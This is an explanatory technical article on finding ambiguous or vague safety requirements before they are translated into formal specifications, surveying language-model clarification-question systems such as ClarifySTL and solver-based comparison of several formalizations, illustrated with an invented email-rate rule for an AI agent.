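# Finding ambiguous safety requirements by asking clarification questions and by comparing several formalizations

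## Why an unclear requirement can lead to a verified but wrong specification

A safety requirement is a sentence in ordinary language about what a system must or must not do. Before anyone can prove that a system meets it, someone has to translate it into a formal specification, which is one or more formulas in a language with a fixed grammar and an exact meaning for every expression. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, call this step formalization, or autoformalization when a computer does it, now mostly with a language model. Rules about behavior over time are often written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program then checks the system against the formula. The translation is the weak point because ordinary wording can allow several readings, and the person or model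 writing the formula may settle on one without noticing that there was a choice.

### What a proof covers

In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan contrast testing, which covers particular scenarios, with formal verification, which proves that a system meets its specification under every possible condition. SMT solvers such as Z3 and CVC5 do much of the proving. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories"; the theories cover things like whole numbers, so a formula can contain a comparison such as "r > 10".) A solver takes a formula and looks for variable values that satisfy it, meaning they make it true. It returns such values, reports that none exist, or reports that the result is unknown.

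To prove that a system obeys a rule, an engineer asks the solver to find a violation. Let S be a formula that describes everything the system can do, and R the formula for the rule. The engineer submits "S and not R". If no case satisfies this formula, the system cannot break the rule.

The solver's query does not contain the author's sentence. The proof connects the system description S to the formal requirement R, and its value to the author depends on whether R means what the author had in mind, which the solver cannot check. (Whether S describes the real system faithfully is a separate question.) Mensfelt and colleagues distinguish two criteria, E and V. A formula meets E if it has the same meaning as the sentence, at least in the respects that matter for the task. V is a computable approximation of E. Any automatic check of a formalization is a V, and a formula can pass it while failing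 E.

An invented requirement for an AI agent with access to a mailbox will serve as the running example:

> If the agent sends more than 10 emails within an hour, it must ask the operator.

"Within an hour" has at least two readings. Under reading A it means the past 60 minutes, a window that moves along with the clock; let r be the number of emails sent in that window. Under reading B it means the current clock hour; let c be the number sent since the last full hour. The two formalizations are:

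- Reading A: r > 10 implies ask
- Reading B: c > 10 implies ask

The current clock hour began at most 60 minutes ago, so every email counted in c is also counted in r, and therefore 0 ≤ c ≤ r.

Suppose the operator meant A and the formalizer wrote B. The agent sends 10 emails between 13:50 and 13:59, and 10 more between 14:00 and 14:10, without asking anyone. At 14:10, r is 20 and c is 10. The agent has complied with B because c, the count since the full hour, has never gone above 10. An engineer who verifies this agent against B gets a correct proof, but the agent has sent 20 emails in 20 minutes, twice as many as the operator meant to allow without a question.

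### Ambiguity, vagueness and translation error

The email requirement is ambiguous because its wording allows two or more distinct readings, each of them definite. A vague requirement instead leaves a boundary unclear. For example, "The agent must ask the operator before it sends a large number of emails" doesn't specify how many emails count as a large number. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook for people who write requirements or contracts, calls a statement vague if it admits borderline cases, and gives "fast response time" as a typical software example. A missing value or time limit can be treated as vagueness for practical purposes, since the remedy for both is to get someone to supply what is missing.

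A translation error can occur even when the wording is clear. Suppose reading A is settled and the formalizer writes "r ≥ 10 implies ask". That formula requires a question at the tenth email, but "more than 10" begins at the eleventh. No reading of the sentence supports the formula, so the formalizer should correct it without asking the operator.

Some unstated details are not defects. Berry and colleagues put general words in a separate category. "Cousin", for example, can refer to a man or a woman, and no one has to decide which. Similarly, "an email" in the running example covers both long and short emails. A method for finding unclear wording has to ignore such words, or it will raise questions about almost every sentence.

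Berry and colleagues remark that the word "ambiguity" is itself ambiguous, because some writers count missing information as a kind of ambiguity and others do not.

### Readers who do not notice that they have chosen

Requirements engineers, who work out and write down what a system should do, ran into this problem long before language models. In *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) discuss a water tank rule from an earlier article on safety-critical software in nuclear power plants. The rule requires the pumps to stop when the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Because the level varies constantly, the rule could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over those four seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum without saying so, which is dangerous when waves are large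 and fast. If the surface swings between 99 and 115 meters every two seconds (invented figures), the minimum over any four seconds is 99, and the pumps keep running even though the water is well above the limit most of the time.

The engineers' choice need not have been careless, since Berry and colleagues admit that they made the same one and saw no ambiguity in the sentence. Nobody had told them about waves, and they point out that the four readings are equivalent on a flat surface. The ambiguity comes from a fact about the tank that studying the grammar would not reveal. Such ambiguities may well be more common than those a reader can find from the language alone. For one requirements document, Kamsties and colleagues cite a count of 4 ambiguities that any attentive reader of the language could spot and 54 that depended on knowledge of the project or its domain.

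Berry and colleagues use the term "unconscious disambiguation" for what they and the engineers did, which was to assume that the first meaning that came to mind was the only one. They cite the requirements specialist Don Gause, who lists it among the five most important sources of requirements failure.

Kamsties and colleagues argue that translating an ambiguous requirement into a formal language often makes the problem worse. A formula has only one reading, so an engineer who misreads the requirement turns it into an "unambiguously wrong" one, and the client's own experts often cannot read the notation well enough to object. Simulating the specification can expose a misreading but cannot rule one out.

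In controlled experiments at two German universities, students who modeled a requirements document in a specification language noticed 9 percent of its ambiguities while doing so. Reviewers who deliberately searched for ambiguities, using a checklist of ambiguity types and a set reading procedure, found 18 percent, or 25 percent when the technique was tailored to the domain. They worked in teams of three and spent 4.5 hours in total. The students who built the model interpreted 72 percent of the ambiguities correctly, but if the 9 and the 72 percent describe the same exercise, at least 19 percent were neither noticed nor interpreted correctly. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the participants were students and the experiments are a quarter of a century old, so the gap between formalizing and deliberately searching is the more useful result.

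However, Ribeiro's (2016) doctoral thesis notes recent studies which indicate that ordinary inspections and discussions resolve most requirements ambiguity. It adds that this process may miss the types of ambiguity that readers resolve subconsciously, because people are unlikely to recognize them. An automatic pipeline that goes straight from sentence to formula to proof also skips the discussions.

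### Harmful ambiguity as disagreement between readers

A standard that forbids all ambiguity is of little use if nearly every sentence can be read a second way when readers look hard enough. The IEEE recommends calling a requirements document unambiguous only if every requirement in it has just one interpretation. Berry and colleagues object that no document meets this standard, since somebody will always understand some sentence differently. They prefer Alan Davis's test, in which ten people each interpret a sentence and more than one interpretation is treated as a sign of ambiguity. This test can still miss an interpretation that an eleventh person would give.

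Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues built a research program on this idea in *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (2006). They treated ambiguity as dependent on both the text and its readers. Wording with two possible meanings is innocuous if all its readers interpret it the same way, and nocuous, or harmful, if they interpret it differently.

Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, applied the idea to pronouns such as "it" and "they", whose referents are often unclear. They split 200 cases from 11 requirements documents into five online surveys of 40 cases each. The respondents were 38 computing professionals (academic staff, research students and software developers), 22 of whom had at least three years' experience in requirements or software engineering. At least 13 people judged each case. Respondents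 saw the one or two relevant sentences, with the pronoun and the candidate nouns highlighted, and either picked the noun they thought the pronoun stood for or answered that they were not sure.

A candidate's certainty is the share of judges who chose it. The analyst sets a threshold τ, above 0.5 and at most 1. A case is innocuous if one candidate's certainty exceeds τ, and nocuous otherwise. In the sentence "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", 7 of 13 judges took "it" to be the schema and 6 chose the system behavior. The leading certainty is about 54 percent, so the case is nocuous at a threshold of 0.8. Judges split 12 to 1 on a sentence about what supervisors may modify, so the leading certainty is 92 percent and the case is innocuous at the same threshold.

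The number of cases that count as nocuous depends on the threshold (τ) the analyst chooses. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, more than 60 percent of cases are nocuous. But with 13 judges, a threshold of 12/13 or higher lets a single dissenter make a case nocuous, and judges sometimes click the wrong box. (At τ = 1, the definition taken literally makes even a unanimous case nocuous, since no share can exceed 1.) Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 in practice, but suggest tolerating less disagreement in documents for safety-critical systems than in others.

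In one of their cases, the judges split 7 to 7 over what "they" meant in a sentence about a data-processing subsystem. Half chose "the CCSDS parameters" and half chose "these parameters". Both phrases name the same parameters, so the split became 14 to 0 once the researchers merged the two answers. Answers with different wording can mean the same thing, so a count of disagreements is of little use until someone has checked whether the answers differ in meaning.

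The measure can flag wording that is harmless in practice. The judges were outsiders to the projects and saw only a sentence or two, so they may have disagreed where the people on the project would not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same wording can be innocuous for one group and nocuous for another. For safety, it is more worrying that the measure can miss a harmful ambiguity. Software engineers surveyed on the pump rule might well have all chosen the minimum, and the method would then have classified the rule as harmless, even though readers can agree on a wrong reading.

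### Two ways to catch the choice

One way is to look for unclear wording before anyone formalizes the requirement. People first did this by hand, with checklists and inspections, and later with rule-based tools. *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (Veizaga, Shin and Briand, 2023) presents Paska, a tool that detects nine kinds of suspicious wording and suggests a sentence pattern for the rewrite. On 2,725 requirements from 13 financial systems, 89 percent of its warnings were correct (precision), and it found 89 percent of the problems that human annotators had marked (recall). But a rule about sentence structure seems unlikely to catch the pump requirement, whose structure is faultless. A language model can also use some knowledge of tanks or mailboxes. In this approach, it reads the requirement, marks the phrase "within an hour", and asks the user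 a clarification question, such as whether the hour is any 60 minutes or the hour on the clock. Kamsties and colleagues warned, and this applies here too, that simply asking readers whether a requirement is ambiguous does not help much, because the main problem with ambiguity is being unaware of it.

The other approach does not depend on anyone noticing the ambiguity. It has a model formalize the same requirement several times and uses a solver to check whether the resulting formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the sentence or a translation needs attention, and for readings A and B the solver can return a concrete case on which the two differ. This approach also has a manual predecessor, in which several people interpret the requirement and their interpretations are compared. Kamsties and colleagues considered this the most effective technique, though practical only for small sets of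 requirements. Berry and colleagues mention that Easterbrook and Callahan used it, with a formal notation for the interpretations, on part of the requirements for the International Space Station. A language model makes it easy to produce more interpretations, but it is less certain that they will differ enough from one another. If several samples all use the clock hour, they will agree, as the pump engineers did, and comparing them will not reveal the ambiguity.

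The two approaches can work together by first flagging requirements that may be ambiguous and then comparing their formalizations. When the formalizations disagree, someone has to judge whether the requirement is ambiguous or one of the formulas is wrong, since both produce the same alarm. The difference between the formulas then has to be turned into a question that a person without training in logic can answer, and a person or a rule has to decide whether the answer is worth the interruption. Until the user settles which meaning is intended, the system may need to run on a cautious reading.

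## Having a language model flag unclear wording and ask about it

The simplest way to find unclear wording with a language model is to prompt a general model such as GPT-4o. The prompt defines ambiguity and vagueness, gives a few labeled examples, and tells the model to ask a question if the requirement is unclear. A developer can instead train a detector, which only classifies requirements as clear or unclear. A developer can also train the model that writes the formula or program, so that it answers an unclear request with a question. Training takes thousands of labeled examples, and for all the trained systems described below, another language model wrote them.

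Some systems combine these options. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained both a detector and a question writer for a coding assistant. The detector rates the clarity of a programmer's request on a four-point scale. If the request is unclear, a second small model, trained on about 10,000 pairs of requests and questions, asks about it. Students with two to four years of coding experience compared this model's questions with those it produced before training. They preferred the trained model in 68 percent of cases for precision and focus, but in only 45 percent for how well the question fitted the task. Every request in the comparison was deliberately vague, so the study did not measure how often the assistant would ask unnecessary questions about clear requests.

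### From a flagged phrase to a formula

For formal specifications, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, combined trained detectors with prompted question writers. Their target language is signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speed or temperature. Its basic statements compare such quantities with numbers. The operator G[a,b] ("always") requires a statement to hold at every moment from a to b time units from now, and F[a,b] ("eventually") requires it to hold at some moment in that interval. With hours as the unit, reading A of the email requirement becomes, for one day:

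G[0,24] (r > 10 implies ask)

Such a formula needs a time interval, a threshold and a logical connective, and ClarifySTL has a category of vagueness for each. A requirement has temporal vagueness if it contains a word like "soon" where the formula needs an interval, numerical vagueness if it contains a phrase like "speed is high" where the formula needs a number, and conditional vagueness if the logical relation between its parts is missing. The two categories of ambiguity are referential, where a word like "it" could refer to more than one signal, and semantic, where the signals are clear but the sentence still has several readings. For example, "within the next 30 seconds, if x1 exceeds 0.2, then x2 should stay below 0.5" could mean that the 30 seconds start now or when x1 exceeds 0.2.

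ClarifySTL deals with vagueness first. Fang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to label a requirement with its type of vagueness or as complete. If this detector flags a requirement, GPT-4o receives the requirement, the type of vagueness and worked examples of that type, and writes a question about only the missing part. The user answers, GPT-4o rewrites the requirement to include the answer, and the detector checks the new version. This repeats until the detector flags nothing. If the user replies that the requirement was not vague, it goes on unchanged.

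The requirement then passes to the ambiguity detector, which works differently. LLaMA 3-8B, this time with its weights frozen, turns the sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a small trained network maps this list to a shorter one. Training uses triplets: a sentence x, a second encoding x⁺ of the same sentence with slight random variation, and a sentence x⁻ from the other class, so that if x is ambiguous, x⁻ is clear. With d for the distance between two embeddings, training minimizes

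max(d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + 1, 0)

This quantity is zero once x⁻ lies at least 1 farther from x than x⁺ does, so training pushes ambiguous and clear sentences apart. A final layer estimates the probability that the sentence is ambiguous, and the detector flags the sentence if that probability is above 0.5.

To write the question, GPT-4o first produces several candidate STL formulas for the same sentence and translates each one back into English, using fixed wording for every symbol. It then compares the descriptions with one another and with the original, writes a report on where they diverge, and turns the report into a question. This is a small version of the comparison approach, with a language model in place of the solver. Back-translation made a large difference. Raters with STL experience judged that 94.6 percent of GPT-4o's questions identified the unclear part of the requirement, compared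 with 67.1 percent when GPT-4o compared the formulas directly and 45.6 percent when it was given an ordinary prompt and a few examples. Using more than three candidates improved the results little. Adding wrong formulas to the candidates lowered the share of correct questions only slightly, from 95.1 to 94.3 percent.

After each answer, GPT-4o rewrites the sentence and the detector checks it again. Once the detector finds no ambiguity, another fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B translates the final version into STL.

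### What became of the answers in the worked example

Fang, Jin and colleagues illustrate the process with a requirement about two signals. If x1 exceeds 0.2 between second 10 and second 150, x2 has to decrease for the next 30 seconds. The vagueness detector reports a missing number, the system asks for it, and the user answers 0.5. The ambiguity detector then flags the rewritten sentence, the system asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time x1 exceeds 0.2. The detector passes the new version, and the translator returns:

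F[10,150] (x1 > 0.2) implies G[0,30] (x2 < 0.5)

The formula seems to reflect neither answer. "x2 < 0.5" limits the level of x2 rather than requiring a decrease. If x2 falls from 5.0 to 4.5, it has decreased by 0.5 but violates the limit. If it stays at 0.4, it satisfies the limit without decreasing. The start time is also wrong. Because G stands outside the brackets of F, its 30 seconds count from the start of the recording. Suppose x1 first exceeds 0.2 at second 100. The user wants x2 to decrease from second 100 to second 130, but the formula restricts x2 only from second 0 to second 30.

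Moving G inside the scope of the first operator would tie the 30 seconds to x1:

G[10,150] (x1 > 0.2 implies G[0,30] (x2 < 0.5))

This is still not what the user asked for. It starts a new 30-second period at every moment when x1 is above 0.2, and it still treats the decrease in x2 as a level. A decrease by 0.5 depends on x2 at two times, but a basic statement in the paper's version of STL can only use values from a single moment, so the engineer would have to define an extra signal that records the change.

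This is a translation error, in the sense used earlier, in a requirement that the system had just classified as clear. One example is not enough to establish how often such errors occur, but ClarifySTL's loop checks the sentence after each answer, and no step checks the final formula against the sentence or shows the formula to the user.

### How well the detectors find defects

To train and test the detectors, Fang, Jin and colleagues built AmbiEval, a collection of 9,200 labeled instances, 6,000 for vagueness and 3,200 for ambiguity. They took clear requirements from DeepSTL and STL-DivEn, two collections that pair sentences with formulas, and had GPT-4o introduce a defect of a prescribed type. To create temporal vagueness, GPT-4o deleted a time interval or replaced it with a phrase such as "within the next period of time". To create referential ambiguity, it replaced a signal's name with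 a pronoun or a general noun. Two people experienced in STL checked that each ambiguous rewrite allowed several readings.

On the 400 test instances for ambiguity, five general models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) classified 43 to 55 percent correctly. Their prompt contained definitions and three examples. Three computer science students with some basic training in STL reached 72 percent, and the trained detector reached 93 percent. If half the test sentences are ambiguous, guessing would score 50 percent, so the general models could barely tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones. They did somewhat better on vagueness, scoring 51 to 68 percent, compared with 79 percent for the students and 91 percent for the trained detector.

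The way GPT-4o made the defects probably inflates the detector's score. GPT-4o produced the training and test sentences with the same prompts, so the detector may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's habits when it introduces a defect. In a collection where clear sentences call every signal by its name, the detector can identify a defective sentence by its pronoun, whether or not anyone would misunderstand it. The detector could learn such clues from 2,800 training instances, while the general models had three examples. The 93 percent therefore measures how well the detector finds defects of the kind it trained on, and its accuracy on sentences that people wrote may be much lower.

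Fang, Jin and colleagues also tested the detector on unclear requirements they had identified in the test portions of DeepSTL and STL-DivEn, where GPT-4o had not added defects. It scored 92.5 percent on DeepSTL and 91.2 percent on STL-DivEn. This is some evidence against the worry, but they do not explain how they identified these requirements, and both collections are artificial. DeepSTL generates its sentences from random formulas with templates, and language models produced most of STL-DivEn's sentences from 120 handwritten pairs.

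The categories also limit what a detector is likely to catch. The pump rule from the nuclear industry gives a level, a duration and a condition, and it names a single quantity, so a detector trained on AmbiEval would probably not flag it. "Within an hour" is more likely to be flagged because it resembles the example about the next 30 seconds. Fang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that requirements with highly domain-specific assumptions may need more categories.

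Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, address cases like the pump rule, where readers understand a sentence differently because they know different things. Their example is "real-time analytics", which could mean every minute to a system administrator and every few milliseconds to a software engineer. A language model first marks terms that could be ambiguous and writes a question about each. The system then looks for the answer in the rest of the specification. If the answer is not there, the system answers the question separately from each of three collections of Wikipedia articles. The collections cover the subject increasingly broadly and stand in for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. If the three answers differ too much, the system flags the requirement.

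Nair and Anish tested this on two public specification documents. The best model for detection, GPT-4o-mini, reached a macro-averaged recall of 0.75. Guessing would yield 0.5 if clear and ambiguous requirements have equal weight, as they normally do in macro-averaging. The score of 0.75 is well below those on AmbiEval, but the two tests differ in both the kind of ambiguity and the origin of the sentences. The method also depends on what Wikipedia covers, which may include waves in water tanks but won't include how a particular operator counts an hour.

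### Whether the questions lead to better formulas

Fang, Jin and colleagues compared translation with and without clarification questions on 2,000 test requirements. Their main measure, formula accuracy, counts the symbols in the reference formula that appear at the same position in the generated formula. The table shows this score in percent for the five general models, first when they translated directly and then when a prompt told them to detect defects and ask about them before translating.

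| Model | DeepSTL, direct | DeepSTL, with questions | STL-DivEn, direct | STL-DivEn, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 34.9 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7 | 32.6 | 52.8 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0 | 38.7 | 51.9 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8 | 40.6 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 54.7 |

Asking clarification questions raised every model's score on DeepSTL by about 4 to 6 points but lowered every model's score on STL-DivEn by about 1 to 3 points. Fang, Jin and colleagues conclude that interactive methods outperform direct translation, but this holds only on DeepSTL, and they do not discuss the decline on STL-DivEn. One plausible cause is the models' weak detection of unclear wording. A model that cannot tell clear sentences from unclear ones will ask about both, and each answer leads to a rewrite that can change the sentence's meaning.

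ClarifySTL scored 67.1 percent on DeepSTL and 70.7 percent on STL-DivEn. The best earlier system, KGST, asks no questions and scored 52.8 and 57.2 percent, about 14 points lower on each collection. (The abstract reports slightly smaller gains than the detailed results show.) The questions cannot explain all of ClarifySTL's lead over the general models, because its final translator was trained on sentences and formulas from these two collections. KGST also uses a fine-tuned translator, and it beat every general model on both collections, including those that asked questions.

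Running ClarifySTL's own translator without any clarification would test the questions better, but Fang, Jin and colleagues do not report that comparison. They do report that on DeepSTL, removing the special components of either the vagueness stage or the ambiguity stage lowered the score from 67 to about 54 or 55 percent, close to KGST's score. This suggests that good detection and good questions contribute a substantial part of the gain over KGST.

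However, formula accuracy is a poor measure of whether the system got the meaning right. Suppose the reference is reading A, "r > 10 implies ask", and the system returns reading B, "c > 10 implies ask". Four of the five symbols match, so the wrong reading scores 80 percent. It scores 100 percent on template accuracy, a second measure that replaces names and numbers with placeholders before comparing the formulas. But if the system returns "not ask implies r ≤ 10", which is logically equivalent to reading A, the formula accuracy is zero because no symbol is in the same position as in the reference.

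Fang, Jin and colleagues add a measure that comes closer to comparing what the formulas mean. They generate sample signals, some that satisfy the reference formula and some that violate it, and count how often the formula being tested gives the same result as the reference. ClarifySTL agreed with the reference on 82.7 percent of the samples for DeepSTL and 84.9 percent for STL-DivEn. The general models again improved with questions on DeepSTL and got worse with questions on STL-DivEn, so symbol matching alone does not explain the odd pattern in the table. Two formulas can agree on most samples and differ in the one case that matters for safety, and an average over samples does not show how many formulas were entirely right.

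### The people who answered

Ten graduate students and researchers, each with at least three years' experience writing STL, answered the questions. Three of them clarified each defective requirement. Human judges then rated 91 to 98 percent of ClarifySTL's final formulas as correct, depending on the type of defect, compared with 58 to 82 percent for the general models that also asked questions. These ratings cover only methods that ask questions, so they do not measure how many formulas would have been correct without any.

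When different participants clarified the same requirement, their formulas matched in 87.2 percent of pairs. Fang, Jin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the participants answered consistently. But many of the requirements lacked a number or a time limit, and three people answering independently would rarely pick the same number unless something pointed them to it. The participants received written guidelines with examples of expected responses, but it is unclear from the study's description whether they also saw the intended meaning. If they did, the 87.2 percent measures how well experts pass on a meaning they were given. If they did not, it is hard to see how they supplied the missing numbers. Either way, the figure does not measure how well a requirement's author, who may not know any logic or have settled on a meaning, copes with the questions.

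ClarifySTL needed an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement on DeepSTL. Replacing its vagueness question writer with an ordinary prompt raised the average to 6.5 and lowered accuracy, so badly written questions took more of the user's time and led to worse formulas. Fang, Jin and colleagues also tested the component that writes the ambiguity questions on 50 clear requirements, using each of five general models. Across the 250 runs, it produced three questions and 19 uncertain or invalid outputs. It produced no questions with GPT-4o, the model that ClarifySTL uses, but with only 50 trials the true rate of unnecessary questions could still be several percent. The check did not include the vagueness stage. ClarifySTL also handles each requirement as a single sentence, so it cannot find the answer to its question in the next paragraph of the document, as the system by Nair and Anish can.

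### Whether models ask when a prompt invites them to

Larger tests of whether models ask clarification questions come from code generation, where a model receives a description of a programming task and hidden tests check the program it writes. These results are indirect evidence about how models handle formal specifications. A programming exercise has a known solution, which the model may have memorized, whereas the meaning of a new safety requirement may be known only to its author. A program can also handle an unstated case by accident, while a formula has to contain an explicit value for every threshold. But both tasks require the model to notice when a description doesn't fully determine what it has to write.

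Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, deleted one to three necessary pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems. For each deletion, they wrote a key question and its answer. In each round, the tested model had to either ask exactly one question, if it found an ambiguity, or return code. GPT-4o judged whether the question matched one of the key questions. If it did, the tested model received the answer; otherwise it was told that there was no ambiguity on that point. The exchange ended when the model returned code or after six rounds.

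The tasks required an average of about 1.6 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29, Qwen3-235B 0.46, GPT-5 0.70, GPT-4o 1.26 and DeepSeek-V3.2 1.54. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.22, but many of its questions missed the deleted information. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length before responding lowered its average to 0.24. The best model asked the key question in 30 percent of tasks with one deletion. No model asked both key questions in more than 8 percent of tasks with two deletions.

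These omissions lowered accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 50 percent of the problems with the full text, but 39 percent when it had to ask for the missing parts. For GPT-5 the figures were about 53 and 41 percent. When Fang, Li and colleagues gave the models the key questions and answers, accuracy came close to the full-text level, so the models could use the information but mostly failed to request it.

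The models were better at noticing a missing unit or number of decimal places than a missing rule for ordering events or breaking ties. Three models asked about every case of missing numerical precision, while none asked about more than one in eight cases of missing comparison rules. Some of these categories appear to contain only a few cases, so their percentages are unreliable. If the pattern holds for formal requirements, though, a model would be more likely to ask how many emails count as "a large number" than what "within an hour" means.

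Deleting part of a task description does not always make it ambiguous. One published case asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators removed an example, and the model then wrote a program that returned a longer palindrome than necessary. The task as published still contains the word "shortest", so the model had enough information and made an ordinary mistake. A score for missed questions will count some of these mistakes as failures to ask.

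### Asking a model whether a requirement is ambiguous

Models behave very differently when the prompt asks them directly whether a task is ambiguous. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, had a language model write four unclear versions of each of 1,304 programming tasks, each with a different type of defect. People checked the versions of 328 tasks one by one. The researchers then gave five models the clear originals and the unclear versions and asked whether each was ambiguous and why, without requesting code.

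Claude 3.5 flagged between 94 and 100 percent of the unclear versions, depending on the type of defect and the source of the tasks. But only about half of its warnings were correct, the same share a model would get by flagging everything, since half of the versions in the test were clear. In one set of 164 tasks, it flagged every version with a semantic ambiguity, and its precision of 50.3 percent implies that it also flagged about 162 of the 164 clear originals. GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-Coder flagged somewhat fewer of the unclear versions, and between 47 and 59 percent of their warnings were correct. CodeLlama missed most of the unclear versions and was no more precise.

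A correct flag also helps little if the model cannot identify the unclear phrase. On the same 164 tasks, GPT-4 flagged about 80 percent of the vague versions, but it identified the right phrase or offered plausible interpretations in only about 37 percent. Questions based on the other flags would be about the wrong thing or nothing specific.

Some of the labels may be wrong. In one example, the original task is to multiply the odd digits of a number. The rewrite drops "odd" and asks for "the product of the digits", which Yang, Hu and colleagues count as vague. Few readers would find this unclear, even though it no longer has the intended meaning, so a model that doesn't flag it has read it correctly. Some of the originals labeled clear may also have a second reading, as Berry and colleagues would expect of almost any sentence. If so, true precision is slightly higher than the measured 50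 percent, but a model that flags nearly everything is still not a useful detector.

Together with ClarifyCodeBench, these results suggest that what a model flags depends heavily on the instruction. Models mostly write code when they can either ask or write code, and mostly answer yes when they have to judge whether a sentence is ambiguous. The general models tested on AmbiEval fell between these extremes and still performed close to chance. The three tests used different models and tasks, so a direct comparison would require giving the same model both kinds of instruction. The models are also dated. Those in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* appeared between March 2023 and January 2025, and the newest ones in ClarifyCodeBench are from 2025. Newer models may do better, but the results for GPT-5 and extended reasoning give little reason to expect that models better at coding will also be better at asking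 for clarification.

### Training a model to ask

Prompting alone may not get models to ask questions if earlier training has taught them to answer every request. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a coding model with seven billion parameters, to ask for clarification. They used Google's Gemini to make programming problems ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and to write a suitable clarification question for each. This gave them about 30,000 training examples.

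On a separate test with defective problems, the trained model asked a question in 64 percent of cases, up from 24 percent before training. The share of cases with a good question, as judged by a language model, rose from 21 to 52 percent. But the share of problems it solved after receiving the answers fell from 42 to 29 percent. Its performance on clear problems hardly changed (74 percent before, 75 percent after), so the training had not harmed its general ability to write code. The paper's summary mentions that this ability was preserved but omits the drop in problems solved after the model received answers. A variant that learned from the prompts as well as the answers asked somewhat less often and solved 35 percent.

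The decline was uneven. On incomplete problems, where the answer to a question supplies something the model cannot know, the trained model solved 32 percent, the same as before. On contradictory problems, it asked in 49 percent of cases, up from 2 percent before training, and its success rate fell from 67 to 36 percent. The untrained model evidently solved many of these problems without asking. It may have recognized the well-known exercises on which the test is based, a possibility that Wu, Khaku and colleagues raise for another model in the comparison.

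The training data may also explain the loss. Each clarification example contains only a defective problem and a question, so the model never saw a user reply or code written using that reply. If this is the cause, training on complete exchanges should recover at least part of the loss. A developer who wants to train a model to ask about safety requirements would also need examples that include the question, the reply and the correct formula.

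## Generating several formalizations and comparing them with a solver

Comparing formalizations with a solver can reveal an ambiguity that the language model does not detect, as long as the model's formalizations don't all follow the same reading. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used this method on the safety requirements of a dialysis machine. They believe they were the first to apply it to software requirements.

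### The procedure

In the queries, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

1. Fix the list of variables that every formalization must use, with a type and a description for each, and write down the background facts C that hold in every possible situation.
2. Have a language model formalize the requirement N times, without showing it its earlier attempts.
3. Discard any formula that the solver cannot parse or that uses a variable outside the list, and sample a replacement.
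4. For each pair of formulas a and b, ask the solver whether any case satisfies C ∧ a ∧ ¬b, and whether any case satisfies C ∧ b ∧ ¬a.
5. Put a and b in the same equivalence group if neither query has a solution.
6. Flag the requirement if more than one group remains, and keep the solutions that the solver returned.

A solution to C ∧ a ∧ ¬b is a distinguishing case, a possible situation that a allows and b forbids. If neither this query nor the reverse, C ∧ b ∧ ¬a, has a solution, the two formulas allow exactly the same possible situations, even if they look different. For example, "r > 10 implies ask" and "not ask implies r ≤ 10" go in the same group.

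### The email requirement in the solver

Besides the counts r (past 60 minutes) and c (current clock hour), the email requirement needs a variable ask, which is true if the agent asks the operator. The background facts C are 0 ≤ c ≤ r. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, which puts each operator before its arguments, the query C ∧ B ∧ ¬A looks like this:

```
(declare-const r Int)
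(declare-const c Int)
(declare-const ask Bool)
(assert (and (<= 0 c) (<= c r)))
(assert (=> (> c 10) ask))
(assert (not (=> (> r 10) ask)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Reading A is false only if r is above 10 and the agent does not ask the operator. Reading B allows this as long as c is at most 10. One solution where the readings disagree is r = 12 and c = 6, which means the agent has sent 12 emails in the past 60 minutes, six of them since the start of the hour, without asking.

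The query C ∧ A ∧ ¬B has no solution. B is false only if c is above 10 and the agent does not ask. In that case, A requires r to be at most 10, which would make c larger than r, and C rules that out. One solvable query is enough to put A and B in different groups. The unsolvable query also shows that A is the stronger formula, which matters when someone has to choose a cautious reading.

Suppose the model formalizes the requirement five times and produces A three times and B twice. The five samples form ten pairs. Three pairs match on A and one matches on B, so 4 of the 10 pairs agree. Two groups remain, and the requirement is flagged.

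### Background facts

Leaving out a background fact can cause a false alarm. Suppose one of the samples is "(r > 10 or c > 10) implies ask". Given c ≤ r, this formula is equivalent to reading A. Without that fact, the solver returns r = 5 and c = 12 as a distinguishing case, although no mailbox can be in that state.

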